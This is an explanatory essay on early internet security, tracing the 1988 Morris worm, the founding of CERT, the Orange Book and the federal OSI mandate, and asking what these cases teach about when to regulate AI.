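# Early internet security as a model for AI regulation

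## Worms, patches and the question of when to regulate

People arguing about how and when governments should regulate artificial intelligence often cite the early internet as a precedent. Researchers built the network in the 1970s and 1980s with little security and few rules. Laws, standards and emergency teams followed after disruptive programs and outages. Some people conclude that governments should legislate only against failures that have already happened, because rules written in advance tend to lock in the wrong requirements. Others see the same history as evidence of the harm that waiting caused. Both arguments now appear in disputes over statutes, including California's law on the most capable AI models.

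Weighing them requires some background on how the network worked, how software fails, how people repair it, and how much anyone can know about a failure before it happens.

### A network without a manager

The internet grew out of Arpanet, an experimental network that the US Defense Department's research agency (today's DARPA) set up in 1969. It stayed tiny for more than a decade. Lottor (1992), in *Internet Growth (1981-1991)*, counted the host computers in the network's registers and found 213 in August 1981, 5,089 in November 1986, 56,000 in October 1988 and 159,000 in October 1989. These are minimum figures because some sites blocked the counting program.

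A small group designed the internet. In *What the Internet Can Teach Us About AI*, Woods (2026) reports that the internet engineer David Clark remembers "just twelve dudes in a room", including someone from the National Security Agency. They thought about security mostly as a matter of keeping strangers out. Clark told *The Washington Post* in 2015 that the designers knew untrustworthy people existed and "thought we could exclude them" (quoted in Bibliobytes' *Internet of Crime?*, 2015).

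No single organization ran the early internet. The best official description from the time is *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), which the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditor of the US Congress, wrote after the first big worm. GAO counted more than 500 networks, each with its own operator, and five federal agencies that ran their own research networks, but it found no lead agency. Each university or laboratory decided how much security its machines needed, on the theory that it knew its own needs best. A DARPA official told GAO that this loose arrangement gave the network the flexibility to grow. The arrangement also left security to systems managers who were often researchers doing the job part-time, and whose skill varied widely.

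The settings also let users keep a file of "trusted hosts", other computers that could connect without a password. This saved typing, but it meant that an intruder on one machine could often move straight on to others that trusted it. One Berkeley researcher estimated that about three-quarters of the computers ran some version of Unix, so a single flaw in a widely shared program could open machines at hundreds of sites.

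### From flaw to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its settings that lets someone do what the system should forbid. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a definition from the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, includes design decisions and configuration among the causes, as well as programming mistakes. The trusted-host file can count as a vulnerability under that definition, although GAO called it a convenience rather than a software hole. Several definitions in NIST's *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, also cover a weakness that somebody triggers by accident.

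A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network without anyone opening or running it. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) uses "virus" in the strict sense, for code that inserts itself into another program and does nothing until that program runs. GAO knew the difference but followed popular usage in its title, which calls a worm a "virus". Because a worm needs no human step, it can spread much faster than people can warn each other about it.

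The cure for a vulnerability is usually a patch, a software update that removes it. CERT/CC divides the road to a working repair into six steps:

1. Someone discovers the vulnerability.
2. The maker of the software, or a go-between, receives a report.
3. The recipient checks that the report is right and decides how urgent it is.
4. The maker develops and tests a remedy.
5. The public learns of the flaw and the remedy together.
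6. The owners of the affected machines install the remedy.

The steps can come out of order, and a delay at any of them leaves machines open to attack. In 1988 most of them were delayed. Berkeley's programmers posted fixes within two days for the two software flaws that year's worm exploited, but several commercial vendors had still not supplied theirs more than a month later. Some vendors held repairs back for the next regular revision of their software, which could take six to nine months.

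Patching was difficult for both vendors and their customers. One vendor told GAO that a single fix required about twelve different patches for its various machines, that each patch had to be screened in case it opened a new hole, and that sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars. It also had trouble keeping track of who its customers were. Systems managers put off installing revisions because they sometimes contained errors, and some sites did not know who their systems managers were.

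Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the hole is. GAO described the result as a race between intruders and the managers applying the fix. In October 1988 Berkeley sent out a patch for a flaw in a file-transfer program. In November and December, after the worm, intruders used the flaw to get into machines at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Mitre Corporation. Mitre had installed the patch on many computers, but not on the one the intruders found. Livermore had patched its Berkeley machines but was waiting for another vendor to supply a fix for the rest. Once inside, the intruders added their own accounts, so closing the original hole no longer kept them out.

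Today attackers often exploit a vulnerability before a patch is available. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning that attacks begin on average a week before the patch comes out.

### Three grades of evidence

In debates about regulating a new technology, it is more useful to sort dangers into three categories than into the usual two, real and imagined. A speculative risk is a possible harm for which nobody has shown a working path. A known mechanism is a path from cause to harm that someone has shown to work, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet. A demonstrated failure has already caused disruption or harm outside a laboratory.

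A four-storey workshop with one staircase and no fire exits may stand for forty years without a death, but anyone who can read the floor plan can see that a fire on the stairs would kill people by cutting off their only way down. That is a known mechanism. If a wastebasket catches fire on the landing one evening and somebody stamps it out, the building has had a near miss, an event that could easily have become a harmful incident but did not. If the staircase burns on a working day, the danger becomes a demonstrated failure. The inspector who comes afterwards learns very little about the mechanism that was not already on the plan, though nobody could have predicted from the plan when the fire would come, or whether it would.

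The best reason to treat a known mechanism as weaker evidence than a failure is that a vulnerability does no harm by itself, as IEEE, the engineers' professional body, points out. Harm also requires someone able to exploit the vulnerability and a way to reach it. Many known flaws never meet either condition.

Worms went through all three grades in thirteen years. John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider* has a "tapeworm", an unkillable program loose in a computer network. In *The "Worm" Programs*, Shoch and Hupp (1982), two engineers at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, quoted the novel and judged such a program still well beyond current abilities. But they had built more modest programs that looked for idle machines on the office network, copied themselves across and used the spare computing power. One night they left a small worm running as a test, and by morning dozens of machines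 had crashed. When anyone restarted one, the worm took it over and crashed it again, and some of the machines available to it were behind locked doors.

The engineers saved the situation with an emergency stop, a special message that made every copy quit. They had built it in because of "an ill-formed but very real concern" that something of the kind might happen. Afterwards, they were left with 100 dead machines around the building.

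From March 1982, anyone who read their paper could know that a self-copying program can escape its creators' control. But the Xerox worm could load only onto idle computers that accepted its request. Engineers had known for even longer about ways to get into a computer without permission. In *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care*, Metcalfe (1973) warned Arpanet's users that many people chose passwords such as their own first name or their computer's name spelled backwards, and that callers could dial in without identifying themselves. Metcalfe also reported that two major computers had recently crashed under suspicious circumstances, and that two high-school students in Los Angeles had got hold of the master password to a third. The worm of November 1988 combined self-copying with break-ins, getting into machines partly by guessing passwords.

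The grade the worm would have received the day before its release depends on how narrowly one describes the danger. Break-ins by people had been a demonstrated failure for fifteen years, and runaway copying was a known mechanism. But nobody had yet publicly shown a program that did both across the internet, so a strict reader could have called it speculative. We can expect each side in a dispute to pick the description that suits it.

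The slogan "act on demonstrated failures, not speculation" is clear when applied to Brunner's novel or to the worm at large. It is unclear when applied to the middle grade of evidence, the 100 dead machines at Xerox. Someone who likes the slogan can reasonably reply that a laboratory demonstration counts as a demonstration. But that reading permits many more early rules than the slogan seems to, and the dispute then becomes how good a demonstration has to be.

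### Rules before and after

A reactive rule is one that a government or other authority adopts in response to a failure, while a pre-emptive rule is adopted before the failure it is meant to prevent. Reactive rules are the norm in this field, and Reynolds remarked in 1989 that computer-crime statutes "notoriously are legislated after the fact". A rule can be both. For example, a fire code adopted after a theatre fire is reactive for theatres and pre-emptive for the schools it also covers. A pre-emptive rule need not be speculative, since a law requiring fire exits before anyone has burned to death is still based on a known mechanism.

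Both camps worry about lock-in, the persistence of a rule or design after its reasons have gone because it is hard to change. Those who would wait to regulate fear that a bad rule will stick, while those who would act early fear that a bad design will. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), which compares the internet's protocols (the shared formats in which computers exchange data) with the new ones for AI agents, gives an example of the second problem in the web's slow adoption of encryption. Pages originally travelled unencrypted, so anyone along the route could read or alter them. The encrypted version, HTTPS, was a published standard by 2000, yet in 2017 half of the most popular sites still did not use it by default. The technology worked, but certificates cost money, set-up was notoriously difficult, and sites lost little by not switching. This finally changed because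 of a free and simple source of certificates, warnings in browsers, and a US government requirement that federal sites support encryption by the end of 2016.

One argument for waiting is that lawmakers cannot tell which of a technology's possible faults will matter until it has failed seriously, and a rule against the wrong fault costs money and may stay in force after the reasons for it are gone. CTVotersCount's *Net of Insecurity* quotes the network engineer David H. Crocker, who calls it "silly" to suppose that anyone could have solved, thirty or forty years ago, security problems that nobody knows how to solve today. Security can also damage what it protects. In January 1989 the Internet Activities Board, a technical body for the network, warned that security might be extremely expensive and might choke the flow of information that made the internet valuable.

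One argument for acting early is that an insecure design becomes harder to replace with every new user. Protection that engineers could have included at the start then takes decades to add, and in the meantime the people connected bear the losses. Clark told Woods that the regulators "came too late to the party" with the internet and understood too little to know what to do.

### What to ask of each case

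The historical cases run from the worm of 1988 to the AI incidents of 2026 and involve rules as different as statutes, purchasing requirements, export limits and technical standards. Some of the responses were not strictly rules. The first response to the 1988 worm was an incident response team, a group that receives reports of security failures, coordinates repairs and warns others. GAO noted that the team had no authority to order anyone to do anything. The cases can still be compared by asking the same five questions about each.

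- What did people know beforehand? The answer should give the grade of evidence, the date, and who had the knowledge, since a danger that is familiar to a dozen engineers may be news to a legislature.
- What did the first failure cost? Figures are often poor. GAO could find no official count of the computers infected in 1988, in part because no organisation had the job of counting them.
- How long did the rule take? There are two clocks here, one that starts when the mechanism became known and one that starts with the failure. For guessable passwords the first had been running since at least 1973.
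- Did the rule address the cause? A law that punishes intruders leaves the flaw where it was. A duty on vendors to supply patches would have helped Livermore in 1988, and would have done nothing for Mitre, which had the patch already.
- Could anyone revise it? A standards body may be able to correct a technical requirement at its next meeting, while a number written into a statute stays there until the legislature finds time for it again.

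## The Morris worm of 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, the first program to spread across the internet without human help. By morning it had filled many computers at American universities, laboratories and military sites with copies of itself, leaving some unable to do anything else.

People who fought the worm recorded what they saw soon afterward. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford (1991) analyzed the program at Purdue University and compiled a timeline from colleagues' messages. In *With Microscope and Tweezers*, Eichin and Rochlis (1989) did the same at MIT. Cornell appointed a commission to investigate its student's actions, and GAO examined the network as a whole.

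### The night of 2 November

Cornell's mail logs show that somebody had been testing part of the program since 19 October. The logs indicate a launch at about 5 p.m. on 2 November, though the Cornell commission thought a time after 7:26 p.m. more likely. The worm reached Stanford by nine, Berkeley by ten and Utah before midnight. On a machine linking a campus to the network, the load average (the number of jobs waiting to run) normally stayed below ten at that hour. It rose to 100 at Utah, and Princeton's main computer crashed when its load average reached 68.

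Many people took a while to see what was wrong. On Thursday morning Spafford found Purdue's machines too overloaded to display his mail, blamed a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. The unread mail included a warning from Berkeley about the worm. The agency that ran the military part of the network learned of the attack by telephone. Its monitors had seen only what looked like routine activity, according to the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988).

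Berkeley's programmers posted a first repair just before 6 a.m. It fixed the mail program, which was one of the worm's four ways in. Staff at Lawrence Livermore installed it on one computer, reconnected the machine as a test, and watched the worm get back in. People at Berkeley and MIT already knew the repair was not enough, but Spafford says nobody told the wider network until he did on Thursday afternoon.

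The most useful early warning came from Andy Sudduth, a friend of Morris's at Harvard. After Morris telephoned him, Sudduth posted an anonymous message at 3:34 a.m. that gave three steps for stopping the worm and ended, "Hope this helps, but more, I hope it is a hoax." The message was stuck for about 20 hours at a relay machine that was offline for most of the crisis. Many sites had reacted to the worm by shutting off mail or disconnecting from the network entirely. Eichin and Rochlis thought that shutting off mail was a serious mistake, because the repairs had to travel over the same network as the worm. Most sites were clean by Friday evening, although stray copies kept attacking until early December.

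### Four ways in

The worm could infect Sun 3 workstations and Digital's VAX computers that used Berkeley's version of Unix or a closely related one. GAO counts four ways it spread.

- Sendmail, the program that passed mail between machines, had a debugging option for testers. With the option on, a message could carry commands in place of an addressee, and the receiving computer would run them.
- Finger, a lookup service, gave callers information about a machine's users. The program behind it set aside a fixed space for the caller's request and never checked that the request fitted. An overlong one spilled into the part of memory that determined what the program did next, so the worm could substitute instructions of its own.
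- Unix stored passwords in scrambled form in a file that any user could read. The worm scrambled its own guesses and compared the results, which left no failed logins in the security logs. It tried the account name, the account name backwards, the owner's first and last names, a built-in list of 432 words and finally the computer's own dictionary. Some sites reported that this broke more than half their passwords.
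- The worm also followed the lists of trusted hosts from one machine to the next.

Whichever route worked, the worm planted a short program that fetched the rest of it, then began again from the new machine. It contained nothing that would destroy data. It also had no emergency stop, although Shoch and Hupp had described in print six years earlier how one had let them stop their runaway worm at Xerox.

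### One copy in seven

A worm gains little from running twice on the same computer, and duplicates make it easier to notice, so Morris had new copies check for an older one on the same machine. If a new copy found one, a random choice determined which of the two would quit. But about one copy in seven skipped the check and ran indefinitely. Spafford guessed that this was a defence against decoys, since an administrator could have run a harmless program that answered the check and made every arriving copy shut down. The courts later accepted the same explanation.

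One lasting copy in seven was far too many, because a machine that the worm reached 100 times carried roughly 14 of them. One computer in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 attempts from Cornell alone between midnight and 7:30 a.m., so a hundred visits was not extreme. If all of those attempts had succeeded, they would have left about 32 lasting copies.

The lasting copies also multiplied. If each can break into H machines, it delivers H new copies, of which H/7 last. When H is greater than seven, each lasting copy leaves more than one lasting successor on average, so the total keeps growing even after the worm has reached every vulnerable machine. On a campus with dozens of computers that trusted one another, H was well above seven. If one copy in a thousand had skipped the check instead of one in seven, 100 arrivals would have left an average of 0.1 lasting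 copies.

Eichin and Rochlis found further mistakes that make 14 an underestimate. When several copies arrived within seconds of one another, most could escape the check permanently. The check often timed out on a busy machine, so overload led to more overload. A copy that was set to quit also kept guessing passwords for a while first.

Nobody could have predicted this mistake by studying the network, because the mistake was in the worm. The overload it caused also led people to discover the worm. Computer experts told GAO that with slight changes the program could have erased files, or altered them unnoticed for weeks. The damage of 1988 is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the open holes were. The same holes could have let in a quieter worm that did no noticeable damage, or a malicious one that did far more.

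### How many machines

Most accounts say that the worm infected about 6,000 computers. The number goes back to a television interview at MIT on Thursday evening, in which two officials told a Boston crew that the internet had 60,000 hosts and that the worm had infected an estimated 10 percent of MIT's 2,000. The 60,000 came from Lottor's count, and Eichin and Rochlis admit that the 10 percent was "a pure guess". Reporters multiplied the two, and some wrote that the worm had hit "at least" 6,000 machines.

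Other estimates are lower. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network told GAO that the total was between 1,000 and 3,000. Spafford put it at under 5 percent of machines, which also comes to fewer than 3,000. But a message from Stanford that week said that most of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix computers were infected. If that is right, Stanford alone had more than 1,200 infections, and the bottom of the Harvard range is too low. The evidence doesn't support an estimate more precise than a few thousand. Infection rates varied between sites. SRI, a research institute in California, found the worm on between a third and a half of the 120 machines it had shut down in one centre, while none of the computers the worm attacked at the University of Pennsylvania were susceptible.

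Estimates of the financial loss are even less certain. The same Harvard researcher put it at between $100,000 and $10 million. The lower figure cannot be right, since two sites alone, NASA's Ames Research Center and Lawrence Livermore, reported losses of $72,500 and $100,000, mostly in staff time. The Cornell commission rejected a computer security trade group's estimate of $96 million as "grossly exaggerated".

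### What people already knew

Spafford writes that the scope of the break-ins surprised almost everyone. Most of the methods should not have.

Metcalfe's complaint about passwords was fifteen years old, and others had since measured the problem. In 1979 Robert Morris, the father of the worm's author, and Ken Thompson, both of Bell Laboratories, described how an attacker could guess Unix passwords by trying lists of likely words. In 1984 Morris and another colleague, Fred Grampp, published a survey of more than 100 password files. They found that an attacker could get into up to 30 percent of the accounts by trying the account name and a few variations on it as the password. The worm tried the same kind of variations. By 1988 the elder Morris was chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center, the government body that held the inquiry into the worm.

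Intruders had already used the trusted-host lists to move from one machine to the next, as Brian Reid described in 1987 in the *Communications of the ACM*, the main journal of the computing profession.

The debugging option reflects worst on the software's makers. Eichin and Rochlis report that several people told Berkeley it was on by default in version 4.2 of its Unix, released in 1983. It was still on in version 4.3, three years later, and in the versions Sun shipped. MIT's main campus computing project had deliberately switched it off.

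Only the hole in finger was previously unknown. Experienced programmers knew that gets, the library function behind it, did not check the length of its input, but nobody seems to have noticed that this made finger vulnerable. The program was so short that the MIT team at first doubted it could contain such a flaw, and several groups did not work out and share how the attack worked until Thursday evening.

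By the grades of evidence set out earlier, guessed passwords and misplaced trust were demonstrated failures. The debugging option was a known mechanism, though fewer people knew about it, and the finger hole was a new instance of a familiar mistake. The Cornell commission largely agreed. According to Meredith's *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (1989), a summary for the university's newspaper, the commission called the flaws of Unix "generally well known" and saw no genius in exploiting them.

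The worm relied mostly on known weaknesses that people had left unfixed. Its attack on finger worked only on VAX machines, so if vendors and sites had closed the other three routes, every Sun would have been safe and the VAXes would have faced one attack instead of four. The benefit might have been somewhat smaller, because Spafford thought Morris could have written a version of the finger attack for Suns in a matter of hours, and Morris might have done so if the easier routes had been closed.

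Part of the reason is that people had not agreed on what to do when they learned of a security flaw. Some wanted to report flaws, and others feared that reports would only advertise them. According to Meredith, the commission found "no clear ground rules" and declined to fault Morris for keeping quiet about the flaws he had found.

### Thirty-four days to CERT

On 8 November the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, brought together more than 75 researchers and officials to review the attack. They agreed on 11 recommendations, including a coordination centre, a specialist response team, better training for system operators, and a bank of telephone lines for emergency broadcasts in case the network went down. Sites had also received conflicting patches and could not tell which were genuine, so participants asked for a way to authenticate them. They also asked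 for legal protection for volunteers whose repairs went wrong.

Most of the list concerns how to respond to the next attack. None of the 11 items calls for software makers to switch off testing features before shipping or to supply patches by a deadline. Eichin and Rochlis, who attended, thought it notable that no vendors took part, and they doubted that the recommendations would be effective.

DARPA acted quickly on the first and third items and founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. Sources disagree about the date. GAO says mid-November. A letter from CERT, which Phreak_Accident reprinted in *Phrack World News*, part of a hackers' magazine, gives a similar but less exact date. Spafford says a separate break-in on 29 November prompted the founding. The official news release is dated 6 December, but CERT's archived copy, DARPA (1988), has 13 December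 at the top.

The Department of Defense's internal *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) mentions a prototype centre that Carnegie Mellon's software institute was already starting for DARPA. Officials cleared the report by telephone on 18 November, and the later date on it is probably when someone filed the copy. So the work began in mid-November, and the second break-in can only have sped it up. The public announcement came on 6 December, 34 days after the worm.

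On the day of the announcement, the Defense Department said CERT was in the "very early stages" of gathering people. CERT's first director, Richard Pethia, recalled in Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) that the first emergency call came that night, from a federal laboratory on the West Coast. The centre soon had five staff and over 100 outside specialists on call.

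### More worms, and a network of teams

CERT served the internet's research users, and the plan was for other communities to set up their own teams. The Energy Department began one at Livermore in February 1989. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) describes another for the military network, whose users had also lacked a central source of security fixes.

Worms also spread on DECnet, a rival to the internet's protocols that linked NASA centres and physics laboratories. The Father Christmas worm appeared there in December 1988, seven weeks after Morris's. In October 1989, as NASA prepared to launch the plutonium-powered Galileo probe, another worm replaced the login screens of NASA computers with a banner from "Worms Against Nuclear Killers", or WANK. Nobody has established who wrote it. One reader commenting on a blog post by the security writer Schneier (2023) remembers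 that these worms exploited standard accounts with known passwords, and accounts whose password was the same as their name. If that is right, computers still had the oldest weakness on the list a year after the profession had read about it.

The WANK worm also exposed how poorly the new teams worked together, and in 1990 they formed FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. By 1994 its members included CERT, the US Air Force and a British government computing agency.

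The teams needed more than a forum to trust one another. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) traces the history of incident response from 1989 to 2005, drawing on interviews with 17 early leaders in the field. A team that warns another about a security hole also gives it the means to exploit that hole, so it has to know who is receiving the warning. In the early years the responders mostly knew each other personally. As the internet grew, strangers joined from companies and countries that nobody in the group could vouch for. By 1999 two leaders in the field were calling for a global system to replace what they considered unreliable trust between individuals.

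DARPA set up the first team in five weeks, but a working system of teams took about fifteen years to build. Technical skill was the smaller part of the problem, and a handbook from the late 1990s advised new teams to value a recruit's willingness to follow procedures well above technical experience. The time went into creating forums where people could meet, training and accreditation, and agreed ways of exchanging data. Slayton and Clarke judge that these had "somewhat stabilized" only in the early 2000s, and some of them never became global.

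### The prosecution

The authorities could also use an existing law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It made it a crime to intentionally access certain computers without authorization if doing so damaged information or prevented authorized use, and caused losses of $1,000 or more. These included federal computers and groups of machines in more than one state.

In June 1989 GAO was unsure whether the act covered the worm. Nobody had yet used it against a worm or virus, and it did not define "access" or "prevents the authorized use". Electronic mail was a permitted way into a computer, so a program that arrived by mail might not count as unauthorized access. Slowing a machine down might not count as preventing its use. The act also did not make clear whether "intentionally" applied only to the access or also to the damage, which mattered for a worm with no destructive code.

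A grand jury indicted Morris in July 1989, and a jury in Syracuse convicted him in January 1990. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction and answered two of the open questions. It held that the government had to prove that Morris intended the access, but not that he intended the damage. It also held that using sendmail and finger for something other than their intended function could count as unauthorized access, even for someone with a legitimate account on the network.

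The 1986 statute covered the worm, which appeared two years later, because it prohibited a wrong (getting in without permission and causing loss) rather than a specific technique. A law that listed the kinds of attack known in 1986 might well have missed this one. In 1994 Congress rewrote the provision to cover the transmission of harmful code directly. The act was less effective at preventing attacks. It was already in force when Morris released his worm, and his indictment did not deter whoever released the WANK worm three months later.

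### What nobody regulated

The other early response was an appeal to conscience. In January 1989 the Internet Activities Board issued RFC 1087, *Ethics and the Internet*, in the numbered series where network engineers publish their standards and opinions. This non-binding document, which also warned of the cost of security, condemned anyone who purposely sought unauthorized access, disrupted the network or wasted its resources.

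Even after the worm, no general rule required vendors to turn off dangerous defaults, tell customers about flaws or supply patches, or required sites to install patches or refuse obvious passwords. Some sites acted on their own. Livermore made all its users change their passwords and altered its software to reject the words that the worm had tried. GAO thought such separate efforts were not enough and asked the President's science adviser to coordinate an interagency group on internet security. It proposed that the group set policy and support existing work, but did not propose duties for vendors. People arguing over California's AI law have since debated whether 1988 was a missed chance to secure the internet.

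There were respectable reasons for holding back. Spafford compared blaming the affected sites to blaming an arson victim for not having built her house of fireproof metal. Many sites had bought complete systems without the source code, and had neither the expertise nor the budget to repair them. The Cornell commission worried that walls built to protect scholars would also block the free flow of information. These are good arguments against putting the burden on universities, but they do not excuse the vendors, who could easily have switched off the debugging option.

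The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory offers one hint of what a binding rule might have achieved. An Army regulation already required every computer to defend its own connection to the network, and the laboratory had set up its machines to block and log improper attempts to enter. According to the National Computer Security Center, the laboratory told the meeting of 8 November that the worm had attacked only one or two of its machines. This is thin evidence from a single site, which was unusually careful because it designed weapons. The defences were also imperfect, since the timetable lists one of the laboratory's machines as a source of further spread, and staff spent about 500 hours on the incident. Still, the case shows that a general duty of this kind was practicable in 1988 and could be written without foreseeing this particular worm.

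Technical standards changed slowly. On a mailing list for internet historians, in a thread that Goodfellow (2026) continued in *Security issues are not discussed in this memo*, the network engineer Brian Carpenter recalled that security sections became normal in the internet's published standards around 1989. Most stayed very weak for years, and the thread's title became a stock sentence for filling them.

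The flaw in finger came from its use of gets, a standard C function. Programmers patched many programs that used gets in the months after the worm, but the function was part of the first official C standard, which was then nearly finished. Spafford expected that people would keep using it and that new flaws would follow as memories of the worm faded. The committee responsible for C removed gets from the standard in 2011.

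## The Orange Book and the federal mandate for OSI networking

When Robert Morris released his worm, the US government already had a detailed standard for secure computers, the Orange Book, which the Defense Department had published in 1983. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use computers meeting one of its lower grades. In August 1988, ten weeks before the worm, the Commerce Department also issued a rule on which network protocols agencies should buy, and it chose OSI, a competitor to the internet's protocols. Both pre-emptive rules mostly failed. Opponents of early AI rules, including the internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller, now often cite the OSI rule as an example.

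### Secrets on a shared computer

The security standard grew out of a military problem. In 1970 the Air Force's Military Airlift Command wanted to run all its missions on one mainframe. Most missions were unclassified but a few were secret, and some of the mainframe's users had no security clearance. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how an expert task force told the Pentagon that nobody could build such a system safely with the technology of the day. Lipner worked on the airlift problem, reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later led Microsoft's programme for writing secure software, so this is a participant's account.

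The threat was that someone without a clearance, or a program acting on that person's behalf, might leak secrets from a computer shared with cleared users. The case for spending money to prevent this rested on expert judgment rather than on any public disaster. In 1972 a second panel estimated that the lack of secure shared computers cost $100 million a year.

At first the Pentagon paid contractors to design operating systems that would prevent such leaks. The most ambitious project lost its funding in 1976, and officials then decided instead to publish criteria and grade ordinary commercial products that manufacturers submitted. In August 1983 the National Computer Security Center published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover. The Department of Defense (1985) reissued it as a formal standard two years later.

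The Orange Book had seven classes. Mario Tinto's *Computer Viruses* (1989), a paper he wrote for the centre after the worm, explains what most of them added.

- D, the bottom class, offered minimal protection.
- C1 let the owner of a file decide who could read or change it, and protected the system's own programs from ordinary users.
- C2 also required the system to identify each user individually, log what each one did, and clear old data from storage before anyone else could use the space.
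- B1 put a classification label on files and enforced the labels whatever the owner wanted.
- B2 required a design with no fundamental flaw that would let someone get around the controls, and gave administrators only the powers their task needed.
- B3 stopped administrators from running untrusted programs while they held special powers.
- A1 required formal, mathematical verification of the design.

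The Orange Book treated the step from C to B as the most important. In a C system, the owner of a secret file could give it to anyone. From B1 upward, the system compared the file's label with the user's clearance and stopped programs from copying secret data into a file that less-cleared people could read. The centre's staff called B1 the "training wheels" for these mandatory controls. They expected manufacturers to pass quickly through C2 and B1 to the real work at the higher levels.

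### Seventy-six evaluations

Many manufacturers had discussed the criteria with officials for years and thought they knew what a product needed. An early draft listed real products as examples for each class, though these were later removed. The draft gave IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as a candidate for C2, but in 1984 it received only C1. According to Lipner, people at the time attributed this to RACF's failure to clear old data from storage, a step IBM's engineers thought would slow the machine too much.

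Evaluators and manufacturers then argued over less obvious points on an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries, many of them about which parts of a system needed access controls. In March 1988 one contributor defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". The Orange Book's documentation requirements for C2 were short, but evaluators came to insist on extensive design documents. Manufacturers hired people to write these documents for the evaluators, while their programmers worked without using them.

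Few customers bought systems in the high classes. In 1990 Digital, the maker of the VAX, cancelled the last high-security evaluation by a major manufacturer because the market was too small. Commercial customers did not want mandatory controls, and in a Naval Research Laboratory experiment a message system built on them proved almost unusable. By then the centre had adopted a lower target, the 1987 policy it promoted with the slogan "C2 by '92".

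Lipner credits the policy with a marked rise in evaluations, but judging by his yearly counts, the rise seems to have come late. The counts total 76 completed evaluations from 1984 to 1998, including repeats for new versions of the same product. Thirty were completed by the end of 1992, and another 28 in 1994 and 1995. Only 15 of the 76 were at B2 or above.

Windows NT shows how long a rating could take. Microsoft's *C2 Security Overview* dates the company's agreement with the centre to early 1992 and the C2 listing of version 3.5 to June 1995. That rating covered NT only as a standalone computer, because its networking was still being evaluated. Microsoft sold NT Server as a network operating system, so the rating did not cover its main use. A networked version, NT 4.0, did not earn a C2 rating until December 1999, more than seven years after the agreement (Microsoft, 1999).

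A rating also gave buyers less information than they might have assumed. GCN's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995) reported that a contractor, I-NET, had reviewed version 3.5 and concluded that a weakness involving start-up from a floppy disk left NT unable to provide the required C2 features. The review was dated a week before the centre's final report. The chief information officer of the Defense Information Systems Agency, who had approved the use of NT, did not know of this finding and told the paper that her agency looked to the NSA "for authority on these matters."

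### A C2 machine and the Morris worm

If more sites had used C2 systems in 1988, the worm would, on the most literal reading, have failed, because a computer with no network connection can't catch a worm from the internet. *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a retrospective by Schaefer, one of the Orange Book's contributors, notes that its authors aimed the classes at standalone systems, though many of them thought the principles applied more widely. Ron Natalie, who had worked on an IBM product aimed at B2, wrote in *Crackers and Worms* (1988), a week after the worm, that he believed the centre "won't even talk to you if you put an ethernet card in the workstation".

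But people did connect their machines, and a connected C2 system would have done better against some of the worm's four routes than others.

- Passwords are where C2 would have helped most. The Orange Book required a system to keep its stored passwords away from unauthorized users, so the worm could not have read the file and tested its guesses unseen. It would have had to try each guess as a real login, which a C2 system could log. Users could still have chosen bad passwords. Tinto left that to site managers, while calling the remedies easy and fairly cheap.
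- C2 had no specific ban on sendmail's debugging option, though an evaluator might have noticed it. Natalie compared the option to the back doors that programmers used on test versions of secure systems, and could only hope that nobody ever shipped those to customers.
- The finger hole would probably have survived. Even B2 dealt with flaws of design, and this was a slip in a few lines of code. An eighth class in the drafts, A2, would have required proof down to the source code, but the authors reduced it to a speculative section at the end.
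- C2 let owners share their files as they chose. A user who listed another computer as trusted was making much the same kind of choice, so that route would probably have stayed open too.

That mostly closes one of the four routes. The expensive classes would have added less than their price suggests. Mandatory controls stop secrets from flowing down to people with lower clearances, but Tinto conceded that they do not by themselves stop a harmful program from spreading upward. A user with a low clearance can write into a secret file, and a user with a high clearance can import software from a lower level. The 1988 worm stole no secrets but used up processor time, which the Orange Book did little to prevent.

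### Seven layers

The Commerce Department's rule was meant to make computers compatible. In the 1970s, computers from different manufacturers often could not exchange data. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) traces Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) to 1977, when representatives of the British computer industry asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for common network standards. They also hoped to open up competition with IBM and the telephone monopolies.

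OSI divided communication into seven layers. The lowest was the physical medium, such as a copper cable. The fourth moved data between computers, and the seventh held applications such as e-mail. Separate committees could write the protocols for each layer. A computer that followed the protocols could in principle exchange data with any other that did.

The OSI standards process was open to any interested party, which made it slow. Computer engineers wanted each packet of data to be routed independently, while telephone engineers wanted a connection set up in advance. The committees included both, which made OSI bigger and more complicated. Delegates even complained about the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply".

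TCP/IP, the internet's protocols, was less complete than OSI, but it was running. Government money had helped put it into Berkeley's Unix, and manufacturers could use it for free, while they had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards from ISO, one at a time. In *OSI*, a reply to Russell, the internet engineer Noel Chiappa (2013) argues that such accounts dwell too much on the standards process. TCP/IP also had a head start in users, and a bigger network is more useful to everyone on it.

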